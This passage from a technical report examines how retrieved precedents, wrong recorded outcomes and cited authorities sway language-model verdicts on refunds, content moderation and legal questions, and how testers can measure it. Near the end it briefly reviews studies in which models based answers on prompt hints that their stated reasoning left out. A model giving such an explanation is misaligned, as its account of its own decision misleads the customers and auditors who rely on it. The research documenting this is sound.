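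The flip rate counts both justified and unjustified changes of verdict, so a low rate can be a bad sign. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven model judges on edited texts. The judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed the verdict, such as removing a condition from a claim. In a retrieval test, judges like these would look stable, but they would usually fail to change their verdicts when better precedents called for it.

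A tester can separate the two by having the retrieved cases rated for relevance before running the model. The raters should not see the recorded outcomes, or they may call a case relevant because they agree with its result. The tester then makes two kinds of swap. Swapping one set of cases for an equally relevant set with the same mix of outcomes should change verdicts no more often than rerunning the model on the same cases does. Replacing a weak precedent with a clearly better one that has the opposite outcome should change more verdicts, and move them toward the better precedent's outcome. Legal experts agree only moderately on relevance, so it makes sense to use several raters and keep only the swaps they agree on.

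If the right answers are known, the tester can also count how many verdicts changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Suppose a new search changes 20 verdicts in 100. If 16 become right and four become wrong, accuracy rises by 12 points. If ten become right and ten become wrong, accuracy stays the same, but ten of the errors are now in different cases.

It also helps to check whether precedents make a model better at telling cases apart or just stricter. Mazzoni and Failla tested this on 14,046 tweets, about a third of them offensive, by adding to each one the five most similar past tweets and their labels. They measured discrimination as the chance that a model gives a random offensive tweet a higher score than a random inoffensive one.

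| Model | Flagged without precedents | Flagged with precedents | Discrimination without | Discrimination with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 47.3% | 40.4% | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Laya | 34.3% | 74.3% | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The precedents helped Jev separate the two groups. With them, Laya flagged more than twice as many tweets and became worse at telling which were offensive, so most of its changed verdicts were unwarranted. On a set of Bluesky posts, however, Laya's discrimination rose from 0.66 to 0.72 while its accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Here the precedents added information, but they also pushed too many scores above the cut-off for flagging a post. Raising the cut-off might have fixed this.

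The hardest case is when two equally relevant sets of precedents have opposite outcomes. A model that follows whichever set it receives is applying its precedents faithfully, but the customer's refund then depends on which set the search returns. Making the model less sensitive to the retrieved set would not resolve the conflict in the case base. The search should return both sets so that the decider can apply a rule for conflicts, such as preferring the most senior reviewer's most recent decision, or pass the request to a person.

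## Changing the outcomes and facts of the precedents

Replacing one precedent with another changes the facts and often the outcome, so a retrieval test can't show which change affected the verdict. Yao and colleagues changed the facts and the outcome separately and found that the two changes shifted the verdict in opposite directions.

When the three past cases were recorded as denials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the study's main model, approved the Steam refund in none of six runs. The researchers then changed only the last line of each past case, from DENY to APPROVE, and the model approved the refund in all six runs. If the outcomes made no difference and each verdict were a coin flip, this result would occur about once in 4,000 attempts. However, this is one request out of 65, and the researchers picked it as an illustration, so the averages matter more.

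### How the experiment separates outcomes from facts

One member of the team paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief, and wrote 310 requests that might be close calls. DeepSeek decided each request four times without precedents. The 65 requests that it approved one, two or three times out of four became the targets.

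The same person then wrote six variants of each target by changing one to five of its facts. In the writer's judgment, the policy calls for approving three of them (the *approve-side* variants) and denying the other three (the *deny-side* variants). The three past cases in the Steam example are its deny-side variants. In the approve-side variants, the customer has the same complaint but has played for only 40 to 90 minutes, which is under the two-hour limit. Three annotators who had not seen the writer's verdicts judged 20 of the 390 variants, and their consensus matched the writer's verdicts on all 20.

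In six conditions, the model saw three variants from the same side, with their recorded outcomes all APPROVE, all DENY or hidden. A seventh condition had no precedents. The researchers ran every target six times in each condition and compared approval rates.

### The label effect and the facts contrast

The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the 65 targets. Without precedents, it approved them 55.1% of the time.

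| Recorded outcomes | Approve-side facts | Deny-side facts |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| Hidden | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The *label effect* is the change in the approval rate when the recorded outcomes switch from DENY to APPROVE and the facts stay the same. It is the average of the differences in the two columns:

label effect = ((44.1 − 5.6) + (73.6 − 28.7)) ÷ 2 = 41.7 percentage points

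The *facts contrast* is the change when approve-side facts replace deny-side facts and the outcomes are hidden:

facts contrast = 33.1 − 59.2 = −26.1 percentage points (−26.2 before rounding)

The negative sign is the surprising part. Precedents whose facts deserved approval made the model less likely to approve the target.

Yao and colleagues repeated the public-policy experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna. They also measured the label effect in three models on 34 requests under the policies of six fictional organisations, which no model could have seen before. The brackets give 95% intervals.

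| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label effect, fictional policies | 53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | 31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | 30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) |
| Label effect, public policies | 41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | 32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | Not tested |
| Facts contrast, public policies | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) | Not tested |

For DeepSeek, the label effect was positive and the facts contrast was negative in all nine public policies. If the signs were random, all nine policies would have the same sign on a given measure about once in 256 attempts.

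The two effects partly cancel when the records are correct. Approve-side cases recorded as approvals led to 44.1% approval, and deny-side cases recorded as denials led to 28.7%, a gap of about 15 points. A team that tested its system only with correct records would find that precedents have a modest influence and miss both larger effects. When the records are wrong, the effects add up. Deny-side cases recorded as approvals led to 73.6% approval, and approve-side cases recorded as denials led to 5.6%, a gap of 68 points.

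*A fortiori* reasoning would justify some of that sensitivity to wrong records. Under the result model, a refund after 120 hours of play would force an approval for our customer, and a denial after 40 minutes would force a denial. A model that treated the records as binding could therefore reason correctly and still react strongly to wrong ones. However, correctly recorded variants usually force neither outcome for a target that falls between them, so they should have left approval near 55%, but both kinds lowered it. The prompt also told the model to decide by the written criteria, and a wrong record is no reason to read those criteria differently.

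### Why approvable precedents lower approval

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call *discriminative inference*, is that the model infers from the approve-side cases what the target lacks. If the three customers in those cases played for less than two hours, the model takes the target customer's three hours of play as the reason to refuse. This can be a sensible way to read precedents, but it goes wrong when the missing fact isn't decisive. Under the Steam policy, for example, a customer over the limit can still get a refund on review.

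The second explanation is a *contrast bias*, in which strong cases raise the standard for the cases that follow, much as an average essay looks worse after three excellent ones. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) similarly found that models rating the relevance of documents in batches usually gave lower scores to documents that followed highly relevant ones, although Llama 2 70B did the opposite in one setting.

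Both explanations fit the finding that the contrast comes mainly from the approve-side cases. The researchers hid the precedents' outcomes and compared each set with a search that returned no cases. Approve-side facts lowered approval by 22.3 points. Deny-side facts raised it by 6.7 points, but the interval for that increase included zero.

A third possibility is that the approve-side cases correct the model by drawing attention to a real weakness in the request. If so, approval should fall mainly for requests that deserve a denial. Three annotators reached a clear verdict on 39 of the targets. The facts contrast was −24.6 points for the 19 requests they would approve and −23.3 for the 20 they would deny. Correction therefore can't fully explain the effect, because the precedents also moved the model away from the annotators' verdict on requests they would approve. With so few requests, though,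 the true contrasts could easily differ by 20 points in either direction.

To separate inference from bias, a tester would need approve-side precedents that qualify under a rule unrelated to anything the target lacks. Suppose Steam also refunded accidental duplicate purchases. A customer who bought the same game twice would have a strong claim, but that would give the model no reason to think three hours of play was too long. Such precedents should leave approval roughly unchanged under discriminative inference but lower it under a contrast bias. The existing data contain almost no such cases. When the researchers used precedents written for other requests, only four of the 65 targets received approve-side cases that all relied on different rules from the target's own approve-side variants.

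DeepSeek approved the Steam request itself in one of six runs without precedents, and in none when it saw precedents with their outcomes hidden, whichever set of facts they had. Approval was already too rare for this request to show much of a drop.

Some systems decide many requests in one conversation, where earlier cases stay visible even without retrieval. In another test, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases before each of 32 targets. Approval was 9.4 percentage points lower after three approvals than after three denials, but the interval (−26.8 to 5.4) included zero. The conversation showed both the facts of the earlier cases and the model's own verdicts, so the effects of the facts and the verdicts may have partly cancelled out.

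*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models in this setting and found that a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers moved later verdicts by about five points. The effect was roughly twice as strong on items where a model's verdict already varied between runs. Temkit describes the movement as toward the earlier answers, but the paper's formula gives movement in that direction a positive score, and the reported average is negative. The size of the effect is therefore more certain than its direction.

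### Earlier experiments with wrong labels

A label effect of 42 points would have surprised many researchers in 2022. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models by giving them worked examples of tasks such as sentiment analysis. Replacing the correct answers with random ones usually lowered performance by no more than five points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the type of text and the possible answers.

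*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) responded that results varied widely around this average. On one hate speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, a small model by current standards, differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. Random labels are also a mild test, because about half of them will be correct by chance in a task with two possible answers.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues instead flipped the labels systematically. When every label was wrong, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually gave the reversed answer. Smaller models did not follow the reversal, and their accuracy rarely fell below chance. Training models to follow instructions also weakened the effect. With every label flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31%, but its instruction-tuned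 version never did worse than guessing. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that small models fail to learn a reversal, with only about half of their answers on film reviews matching the flipped labels.

Following the flipped labels was arguably right in those experiments, because the examples were often the only statement of the task. In the refund experiment, a written policy defines the task and takes priority over the precedents. The label effect therefore shows more than an ability to pick up a pattern, because the precedents changed verdicts that the policy was supposed to determine.

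Yao and colleagues always gave their three precedents the same outcome in the main experiments, which might have inflated the label effect. *In-Context Fixation* (Ming Liu, 2026) found that small models not trained to follow instructions did fairly well with a mixture of labels, but their accuracy fell to 12% or less when all eight examples had the same label and the correct answer was the other one. For one model, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels matched and zero when all eight did. Identical outcomes are unlikely to explain all of the label effect in Yao and colleagues' experiments, because their prompt named both possible answers and the models did not simply copy the label. Varying the balance of outcomes, as suggested for retrieval tests, would show how much this matters.

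### Near-copies and other requests' precedents

Changing the precedents' outcomes matters much more when the precedents closely resemble the target. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found in *Z-ICL* that random labels did little harm when the examples were chosen at random, but considerable harm when they were the nearest matches to the test item. When one of the examples was identical to the test item and had the wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 74% of the time. Lyu and colleagues call this the *copying effect*.

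The refund experiment has a similar pattern. In a new set of runs, DeepSeek judged each target with the target's own variants and, separately, with the variants of another request under the same policy.

| Precedents | Label effect | Facts contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of the target | 42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) | −29.0 (−42.8 to −15.2) |
| Near-copies of another request | 9.0 (0.0 to 16.5) | −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3) |

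The label effect shrank by about four fifths, while the facts contrast shrank by about a quarter. Similarity may not be the only cause, because the two sets of precedents also differ in their facts and in the rules they rely on.

When the precedents come from another request, their facts have more influence than their outcomes. The study's averages, when combined, imply that the approval rate would be about seven points lower with correctly recorded approvals as precedents than with correctly recorded denials. The gap could be due to chance, but adding good precedents for approval may not raise the approval rate.

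A real system's case base determines which row of the table applies to it. An airline with thousands of refund requests for the same cancelled flight will often retrieve near-copies, while a small insurer may have nothing closer than another claim under the same policy. Yao and colleagues wrote all their precedents for the study, so neither row measures the effect in an ordinary stream of requests. On the fictional policies, a third kind of precedent, clear-cut cases under the same policy, gave label effects of 15 to 23 points.

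### Clear cases and models that think first

To test requests that were not close calls, the researchers took 72 cases from outside the selected 65, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. The label effect was 4.0 points, which narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance. This is only limited evidence that labels matter less for such requests, because these cases had no near-copies of their own and received another request's precedents. Even the borderline targets showed an effect of only 11.5 points under those conditions.

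Luna's results suggest that near-copies can change verdicts that look settled. The researchers chose the 65 targets because they were borderline for DeepSeek, but Luna gave the same verdict on 45 of them in all six runs without precedents. Switching the outcomes of near-copies still moved approval by 27.2 points on those 45, compared with 45.0 points on the other 20. Some of the 45 may have been fairly close calls, since a model with a 90% chance of approving a request will approve it six times in a row more than half the time.

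For questions with a definite answer, precedents may help even when their outcomes are wrong. DeepSeek judged 24 requests that required one step of arithmetic, such as counting the days since a purchase. It was right 79.9% of the time without precedents, 93.8% with correctly recorded precedents and 81.2% with every precedent's outcome reversed. The difference between correct and reversed outcomes was not statistically significant, but these figures don't establish that wrong outcomes are harmless in such cases.

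Letting the model think before answering reduced the label effect but did not remove it. On the fictional policies, the effect was 37.5 points with thinking and 55.1 without. Thinking also lowered the approval rate when no precedents were given from 54.4% to 25.0%, which may account for part of the reduction. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise found that an earlier reasoning model readily followed mislabelled examples. The model's reasoning was longest when three quarters of the labels were wrong, and shorter when all of them were wrong.

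The label effect was similar, at 41 to 46 points, whether the precedents came in a user's message, in the model's own earlier message or from a lookup tool. In the Steam runs with switched outcomes, one of the model's stated reasons mentioned "similar past cases", though a stated reason isn't necessarily the real cause.

### Re-deciding the stored outcomes

A large label effect makes wrong records more harmful. If a quarter of the outcomes in a case base are wrong, about 58% of searches that return three cases will include at least one wrong outcome (1 − 0.75³). Yao and colleagues tested a possible safeguard, in which a second model call, the *verifier*, decides each retrieved case again from its facts alone, and its decision replaces the stored outcome.

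They built a store of 468 past cases under the fictional policies, reversed some of the outcomes, and used keyword search to retrieve three cases for each of the 34 borderline requests. They planned to measure whether verdicts moved toward the wrong outcomes in the retrieved cases. Suppose a search returns two cases that should be denials and one that should be an approval, but one of the denials is recorded as an approval. A verdict that changes from DENY to APPROVE then counts as +1, and one that changes from APPROVE to DENY counts as −1.

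When a quarter of the outcomes were reversed at random, using the records as stored gave an average score of 15.7 points. The researchers had aimed to cut this by at least 70%, to about 4.7 points. The four versions of the verifier cut it by only 31% to 50%, to between 10.8 and 7.8 points, and with so few requests, even those reductions could have been due to chance.

The verifier fell short partly because it makes mistakes of its own, which count in the score just as stored errors do. It never sees the stored outcomes, so it makes those mistakes even when every record is correct. The researchers therefore added an analysis, not planned in advance, that measured only movement toward the errors in the store. The table gives the results in percentage points for a store in which a quarter of the outcomes are wrong. In the last column, the errors are in the cases that the search ranks highest.

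| Use of the retrieved cases | Errors at random | Errors in top-ranked cases |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes as stored | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| As stored, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| As stored, majority vote over four runs | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Outcomes hidden | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek re-decides every case | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Haiku re-decides every case | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 |

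The scores for hidden outcomes and no precedents are not zero, even though the model saw no wrong outcomes in either condition. The scores compare its verdicts with those based on correct records, and removing a correct record can also change a verdict.

On this measure the verifier removed most of the damage and did much better than a majority vote or an instruction to be careful. But the original goal also matters, because a customer doesn't care whether the store or the verifier caused a wrong outcome. Even with a perfectly clean store, verdicts with a verifier differed from ordinary ones 22% to 30% of the time, compared with 15% when the researchers repeated the ordinary run. DeepSeek also had an advantage as a verifier, because it had already confirmed many of the store's "correct" outcomes.

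Hiding the precedents' outcomes takes less work and worked about as well against random errors. But it doesn't remove the contrast with the precedents' facts, so approvable precedents would still make approval less likely.

The case base in this experiment never changed, but a deployed system may add each new verdict to its case base, where an error can become a precedent for further errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three AI agents that kept records of their past work. The more similar a new task was to a recorded one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the recorded output, which helps accuracy only if the record is right. The table shows the success rates of two of the agents under different rules for adding records.

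| Rule for adding records | Hospital records agent | Driving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Add nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Add what matches the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Adding every verdict was worse than adding none for both agents. Adding only the verdicts a model approved worked for the hospital agent, but the driving agent did better with its original records. The last rule stands in for careful human review, but it needs a known right answer, which close calls rarely have. A refund team could instead keep unreviewed verdicts out of the case base and have its reviewers focus on the records that searches return most often, because wrong outcomes in those records moved verdicts more than twice as far.

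## Whether the precedent a model cites drives its verdict

Switching the recorded outcomes shows that precedents can move a verdict, but a customer or auditor often sees only the one precedent that the model names. Suppose a model denies the Steam refund and cites the earlier denial of the customer with 120 hours of play. That citation can be wrong in three ways, because it implies three separate claims:

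- The past case exists and ended in a denial.
- The past case supports a denial here.
- The verdict depended on the past case.

A clerk can check the first claim against the case base, and a careful reader can check the second by comparing the two customers. The third is the only causal claim, and nobody can check it by reading, because a model that would have denied the refund anyway could produce the same text.

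Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also influenced the statement. A model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any retrieved document that supports the answer. They call this *post-rationalisation*.

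### Four ways to test dependence

To test the third claim, a tester edits the cited precedent, keeps the rest of the input unchanged and runs the model again. Each kind of edit needs its own control, in addition to the usual reruns on identical input.

| Edit to the cited precedent | Control | If verdicts change more than in the control | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Delete a retrieved case that the model did not cite | The verdict needed this precedent | The verdict did not need it, though it may still have played a part |
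| Replace it with an irrelevant case of similar length | Replace an uncited case in the same way | As for deletion, and a shorter prompt can't be the cause | As for deletion |
| Reverse its holding (what the court decided) | Reword the holding without changing its meaning | The verdict depends on what the precedent decided | The model disregarded the holding, or other support outweighed it |
| Hide its name | Change a name with no legal significance | The model used the name, perhaps to recall the case from training | The text was enough without the name |

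Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a test without a control can be badly misleading. They asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

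In one version of this test, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, so the baseline, meaning the citation rate with nothing planted, was 100%. With the words planted, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which doesn't show that the planted words attracted citations. In the main version, the researchers used passages that the answer had not cited for the sentence being tested, so the baseline was zero. The planted words then attracted 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on a set based on other web text. Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they had no such baseline, so their figure may include citations that the planted words didn't cause.

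Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that citing the cartoon summary could be defensible for a model told to answer from the passages, because the edited summary contains words from the answer.

Edits also have to be complete. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge replaced facts in retrieved passages with false ones to see whether a model's answers would change to match. At first they edited only the body of each passage, so the model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they corrected this and dropped questions that gave away the original value, the share of answers that seemed to come from memory fell by roughly half. A court opinion may state its result in the summary, the reasoning and the final order, so a tester who reverses the holding has to change all of them.

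The largest model in that study, with 14 billion parameters, often detected the edits. In about a quarter of its records, it gave both the false value and the true one and flagged the source as apparently wrong. If the ginger beer case was in a model's training data, the model could likewise detect a reversed ruling, so unpublished cases make better test material than famous ones.

### When two precedents support the same outcome

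A verdict can depend on precedents without needing any particular one. If a decider selects all three Steam denials under Chen and Zhang's binding procedure, deleting any one of them changes nothing, because the other two still produce a denial. Three separate deletion tests would show no effect, even though the procedure decides purely by counting precedents.

Measuring probabilities instead of verdicts is more sensitive, but it doesn't solve the problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in terms of precedents is:

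effect of precedent i = log P(verdict | all precedents) − log P(verdict | all precedents except i)

Removing a precedent has zero effect if the remaining precedents make the verdict just as likely. The paper also describes a rule that attributes the answer to the model's prior knowledge when no single removal makes that answer less likely. Three interchangeable precedents could trigger this rule even if the model knew nothing about the matter.

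*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works through the extreme case, in which three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so deletion gives all three zero credit. The Shapley value instead averages what each agent adds over every order in which the three could join. Each agent comes first in a third of the orders, adding 14 points in those and nothing in the rest, so each gets 14 ÷ 3, or about 4.7 points.

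The problem is common in real documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, gave four models pages from long reports in which the same fact appeared more than once, for example in a chart and in a sentence about the chart. When the researchers covered only the location that a benchmark lists as the source, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every location they had found, 20% to 53% did. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, a test that covered one location would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers. Each model gave only 25 to 32 correct answers, but the gap is far too large for the small sample to explain.

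One remedy is to remove all at once the precedents that support the verdict. In the Steam example this would leave no precedents, and in a mixed set it would leave only approvals, which might itself push the model towards approval. Replacing the denials with irrelevant denials would largely avoid this. Running the model with each precedent alone also helps. If the 120-hour case by itself makes a denial much more likely, it is sufficient to affect the verdict, even if the other two make it unnecessary.

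None of these tests can show which of two equivalent precedents the model used, as Yuan and colleagues point out. This hardly matters to the customer, since both lead to a denial, but a team that wants to overrule one of them would need to know which past verdicts to reopen.

### Replacing the legal authority

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran the most direct test so far of whether a model's legal verdict depends on the authority it names. They told seven open-weight models (8 to 70 billion parameters) to reason step by step, name the authority they relied on and give a verdict. They then replaced the authority, kept the facts fixed and measured how often the verdict changed, a rate called *verdict-swap sensitivity*.

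| Task | What the researchers replaced | Verdict-swap sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD: choose which of five holdings a cited US precedent stands for | The precedent's name | 0.0% to 21.7% |
| European Court of Human Rights: was this article violated? | The article | 31.0% to 65.5% |
| US Supreme Court: is this the opinion's subject area? | The subject area | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| ContractNLI: does this agreement contain this obligation? | The obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% |

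The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. That is surely right, if only because the prompt required the models to name one, so nearly every answer does, whether or not its verdict depends on that authority.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Only CaseHOLD involves a precedent, and the researchers changed only its name, to "Doe v. Roe". The surrounding text, the five possible answers and the right answer stayed the same. A model that works out the holding from the text should keep its choice, so this tests whether an irrelevant change affects the verdict. On that reading, Qwen3-8B did best because it never changed its answer. The researchers accept that the name may be redundant. The sample was also small, with 18 usable cases for Qwen3-8B. A model that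 changes 15% of its answers on average would still change none in 18 cases about one time in 20.

In the other three tasks, the swap changed the question itself. Whether prison staff violated Article 8 (private and family life) is a different question from whether they violated Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), but both may have the same right answer. Without knowing how often the right answers differ, nobody can tell whether a sensitivity of 45% is too low. For the contracts, the researchers found that the right answers differed in 12 of the 30, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time. Every model changed its verdict slightly more often than that.

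Qwen3-8B didn't always change the right verdicts, though. It changed its verdict on eight of the 12 contracts where it should have, and on five where it shouldn't have. That is a real weakness, but it looks more like ordinary error than a failure to consult the obligation.

The researchers ran several comparisons on human rights cases with five of the models. The first three columns cover the original cases, and the last covers a new sample in which exactly one of the two articles was violated. Each figure is the percentage of verdicts that changed.

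| Model | Question reworded | Article replaced by a placeholder | Article 8 replaced by Article 3 | Same swap, right answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

In every model, rewording the question changed fewer verdicts than replacing the article did, so the models reacted to more than the wording. Sadhu and colleagues treat verdict changes with the placeholder, which had no legal standing, as a measure of general instability. But a model arguably should change some of these verdicts. Half of the original cases were violations of Article 8, and nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist, so a perfect model would change about half of its verdicts. By that standard, Gemma's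 10% is the worst result in the column.

The last column is the best evidence, because a model that answered both questions correctly would change its verdict every time. Models make some mistakes, though, so the expected rate is below 100%. Qwen3-8B was right on 88.9% of the original cases. If it were equally accurate on both articles and its errors were independent, its verdicts would differ whenever it was right twice or wrong twice, which is about 80% of the time (0.889² + 0.111²). The observed figure was 48%. The observed figure was also lower than the calculated one for the other four models, though only by four points for Llama 3.1 8B. On the Supreme Court task the observed figures were 33% to 67%, again below what the models' accuracy would suggest.

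So these models probably tend to give the same verdict whichever authority the question names. They may be reacting to how bad the facts are, or they may not know what each article covers. The experiment can't separate these explanations. With about 30 cases per condition, most of the differences between models could be due to chance. For example, the 95% interval for Qwen3-14B's 31.0% runs from 14% to 48%.

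Repeated mentions of the authority were no better a sign that the verdict depended on it. The researchers used each model's internal activity to estimate when its verdict settled, then checked whether the model named the authority again afterwards. On the Supreme Court task, Qwen3-14B did so in every case but had the lowest sensitivity, 30.0%. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 10% of cases and had the highest sensitivity, 76.7%.

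A test closer to precedent-based judgment would keep the question fixed. The Steam customer would always ask for a refund, and the tester would replace the cited case with one whose facts are just as close but whose holding calls for the opposite verdict. Yao and colleagues came closest to this when they switched the precedents' outcomes, but they switched all three at once and did not ask which precedent the model would cite.

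### Memory and retrieved passages

Tests on factual questions are cleaner, because the tester can change a single date in a passage and see which date the model gives. Abbas and colleagues counted an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false value and from memory if it gave the original. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that gave either value came from memory. Within one family of models, this share generally rose with model size. The four larger models included a citation in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their answers from the passages.

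These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a memory rate of 4.6% when a date was moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. Models could treat a reversed holding similarly, following it only when the result seems plausible.

The usual software for checking whether a cited passage supports an answer, which judges whether one text follows from another, did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is inevitable, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument works for ordinary retrieval, but it doesn't explain their result, because the edited passages in the experiment contradicted every answer from memory. A competent reader would have noticed the different date, so the failure is evidence about the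 software as much as about the principle of checking for support.

Deleting passages one at a time did only a little better, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 at telling the two kinds of answer apart. The scores use the measure of discrimination that Mazzoni and Failla used for tweets, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without any passages averaged 0.79. Even with this comparison, more than half of the warnings would have been false alarms, because answers from memory were rare.

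For 220 of the answers, the 7-billion-parameter model could state the original value without any passages, but it followed the edited passage anyway for 191 of them. So if a model also denies the Steam refund when it is run without precedents, that doesn't show it ignored the ones it received.

There is also some evidence that citing and answering are partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B as it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" when given either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Copying the activity at the answer had less effect. They infer that the model cites partly because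 the same name appears in the question and the document.

If larger models work similarly, a refund model might cite a past case because it concerns the same game, regardless of the reasons for that decision. But this result comes from one small model answering one-fact questions about one-sentence documents, and reading a precedent is a very different task.

### Tracing a prediction to its training cases

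Some systems learn from past cases during training instead of retrieving them. The precedents are then in the model's parameters, so a tester can't edit them in the prompt. The direct test would be to remove one case from the training data, retrain the model and see how its prediction for the target case changes. Testing every case in a training set of 8,000 this way would require training 8,000 models.

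*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. The idea is to give one training case slightly more weight and calculate how the best parameters would shift, and then how that shift would change the model's error on the target case:

influence of training case z on target case t = −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) and g(t) are the gradients of the model's error on the two cases, which show how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the trained parameters. If the two gradients point in similar directions after adjustment for this curvature, extra weight on z reduces the error on t, so the influence is negative.

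In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) applied this to small language models trained to predict violations in European Court of Human Rights cases. They compared the influence scores with the past cases that the judges cited and with the much larger set of past cases in which the parties had claimed violations of the same articles. The highest rank correlation was 0.18, for cases in the larger set with the same positive outcome. For cited cases, no correlation exceeded 0.013. Precedents that the judges had distinguished showed almost no correlation on either measure.

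The very low correlation for cited cases, 0.013, is hard to interpret because courts cite so few cases. Suppose a court cites three of 8,000 training cases, and a model gives exactly those three the highest influence scores. The rank correlation between the scores and a yes-or-no marker for citation would still be only about 0.03, because the marker is "no" for nearly every case. Claimed cases outnumber cited ones by about 320 to 1, which raises the maximum possible correlation up to 18-fold. This difference in numbers could explain much of the gap between 0.013 and 0.18. The 0.18 correlation for claimed cases is more informative, but it shows only a weak relationship.

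Accuracy was also a poor guide to the use of precedent. The most accurate of the four models (F1 score 0.68) had an overall correlation of 0.085, and the least accurate (0.64) had 0.137. The four models were fairly similar in accuracy, though, and all are far smaller than current language models, so the study is best read as an early demonstration of the method.

Influence functions have the same limitation as deletion because they estimate the effect of one case at a time. If 200 training cases reflect the same rule, each will have little influence, even if the prediction depends heavily on the group.

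### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

When a model explains its verdict, it makes further claims about what caused that verdict, and these also need testing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. A refund model could similarly follow the outcomes of three past cases but cite only the policy in its explanation. The review also describes experiments in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer. A model probably needs written reasoning more often to count the days since a purchase than to make a close call it could decide immediately. In other experiments, models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

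*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes testing a model's explanation by changing the fact the model called decisive. Suppose the model says the 120-hour denial applies because both customers played past the two-hour limit. The tester rewrites the precedent so that its customer played for 90 minutes and was still denied. If the explanation was accurate, the model should stop relying on the case for that reason. If it cites the same case for a new reason and reaches the same verdict, the first explanation was probably inaccurate.

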